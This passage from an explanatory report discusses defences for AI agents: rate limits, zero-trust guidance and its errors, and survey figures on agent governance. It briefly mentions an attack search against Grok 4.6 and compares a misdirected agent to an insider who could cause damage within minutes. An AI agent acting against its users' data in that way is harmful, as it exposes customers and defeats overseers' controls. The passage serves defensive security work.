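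The question also leads people to undervalue controls that limit losses. Suppose an attacker gains access to all 480 customer records, and the security team needs 30 minutes to notice. At one record per second, the attacker copies them all in eight minutes. With a limit of one per minute, the attacker has only 30 when the team notices. Combined with a fast shutdown, the limit protects the other 450 records, even though it doesn't make any of them impossible to steal.

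*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* questions whether attackers have unlimited patience, since running a model costs money. The search for an attack on Grok 4.6 in *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* ended early because of its cost, which is some evidence for this view. But a criminal who expects to gain more than the search costs does not have that reason to stop.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* makes the more serious complaint that the guide names no authors, cites no sources, and so amounts to a commercial. It finds the technical content competent but identifies mistakes in the rest. The guide's history of zero trust jumps from a 1994 thesis to NIST's 2020 text, leaving out the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. The guide is also wrong that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. Civilian agencies had initial objectives for 2024, and the Defense Department must complete 91 specified activities by 2027.

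These errors don't affect the advice on tokens or sandboxes, which NIST and others support independently. They matter more for the guide's claims about attackers' costs or success rates that a reader can't trace. Each control also comes with a note on how Anthropic's own product supports it. The company can use the guide to find controls it has overlooked, and its own acceptance test to judge whether they work. For requirements backed by a public body, it can use the ten tenets that NIST published in October. Steps 2 and 6, for example, test whether an agent's access is temporary and revocable.

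### How many companies have these controls

The available figures suggest that many companies lack even the basics, but most come from firms and trainers with something to sell. In a survey cited by NHI Management Group, only 52% of companies said they could track and audit the data their agents access. This is best treated as a vendor survey. According to SANS, roughly 80% of non-human identities, which include service accounts and other software as well as agents, are outside any governance framework.

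Resilient Cyber judges that most organisations are still between the first two of the four stages in CISA's zero-trust maturity model, even for their human users. Clinton cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. He compares a misdirected agent to such an insider, but an agent could do the same damage in minutes.

None of these figures measures whether isolation works. A company that can audit its agents' access might still let Ben fetch Ana's memories by their ID numbers. Running the same acceptance test at many companies and reporting all the results, including failures, would be much more informative than counting the companies that say they have a control.
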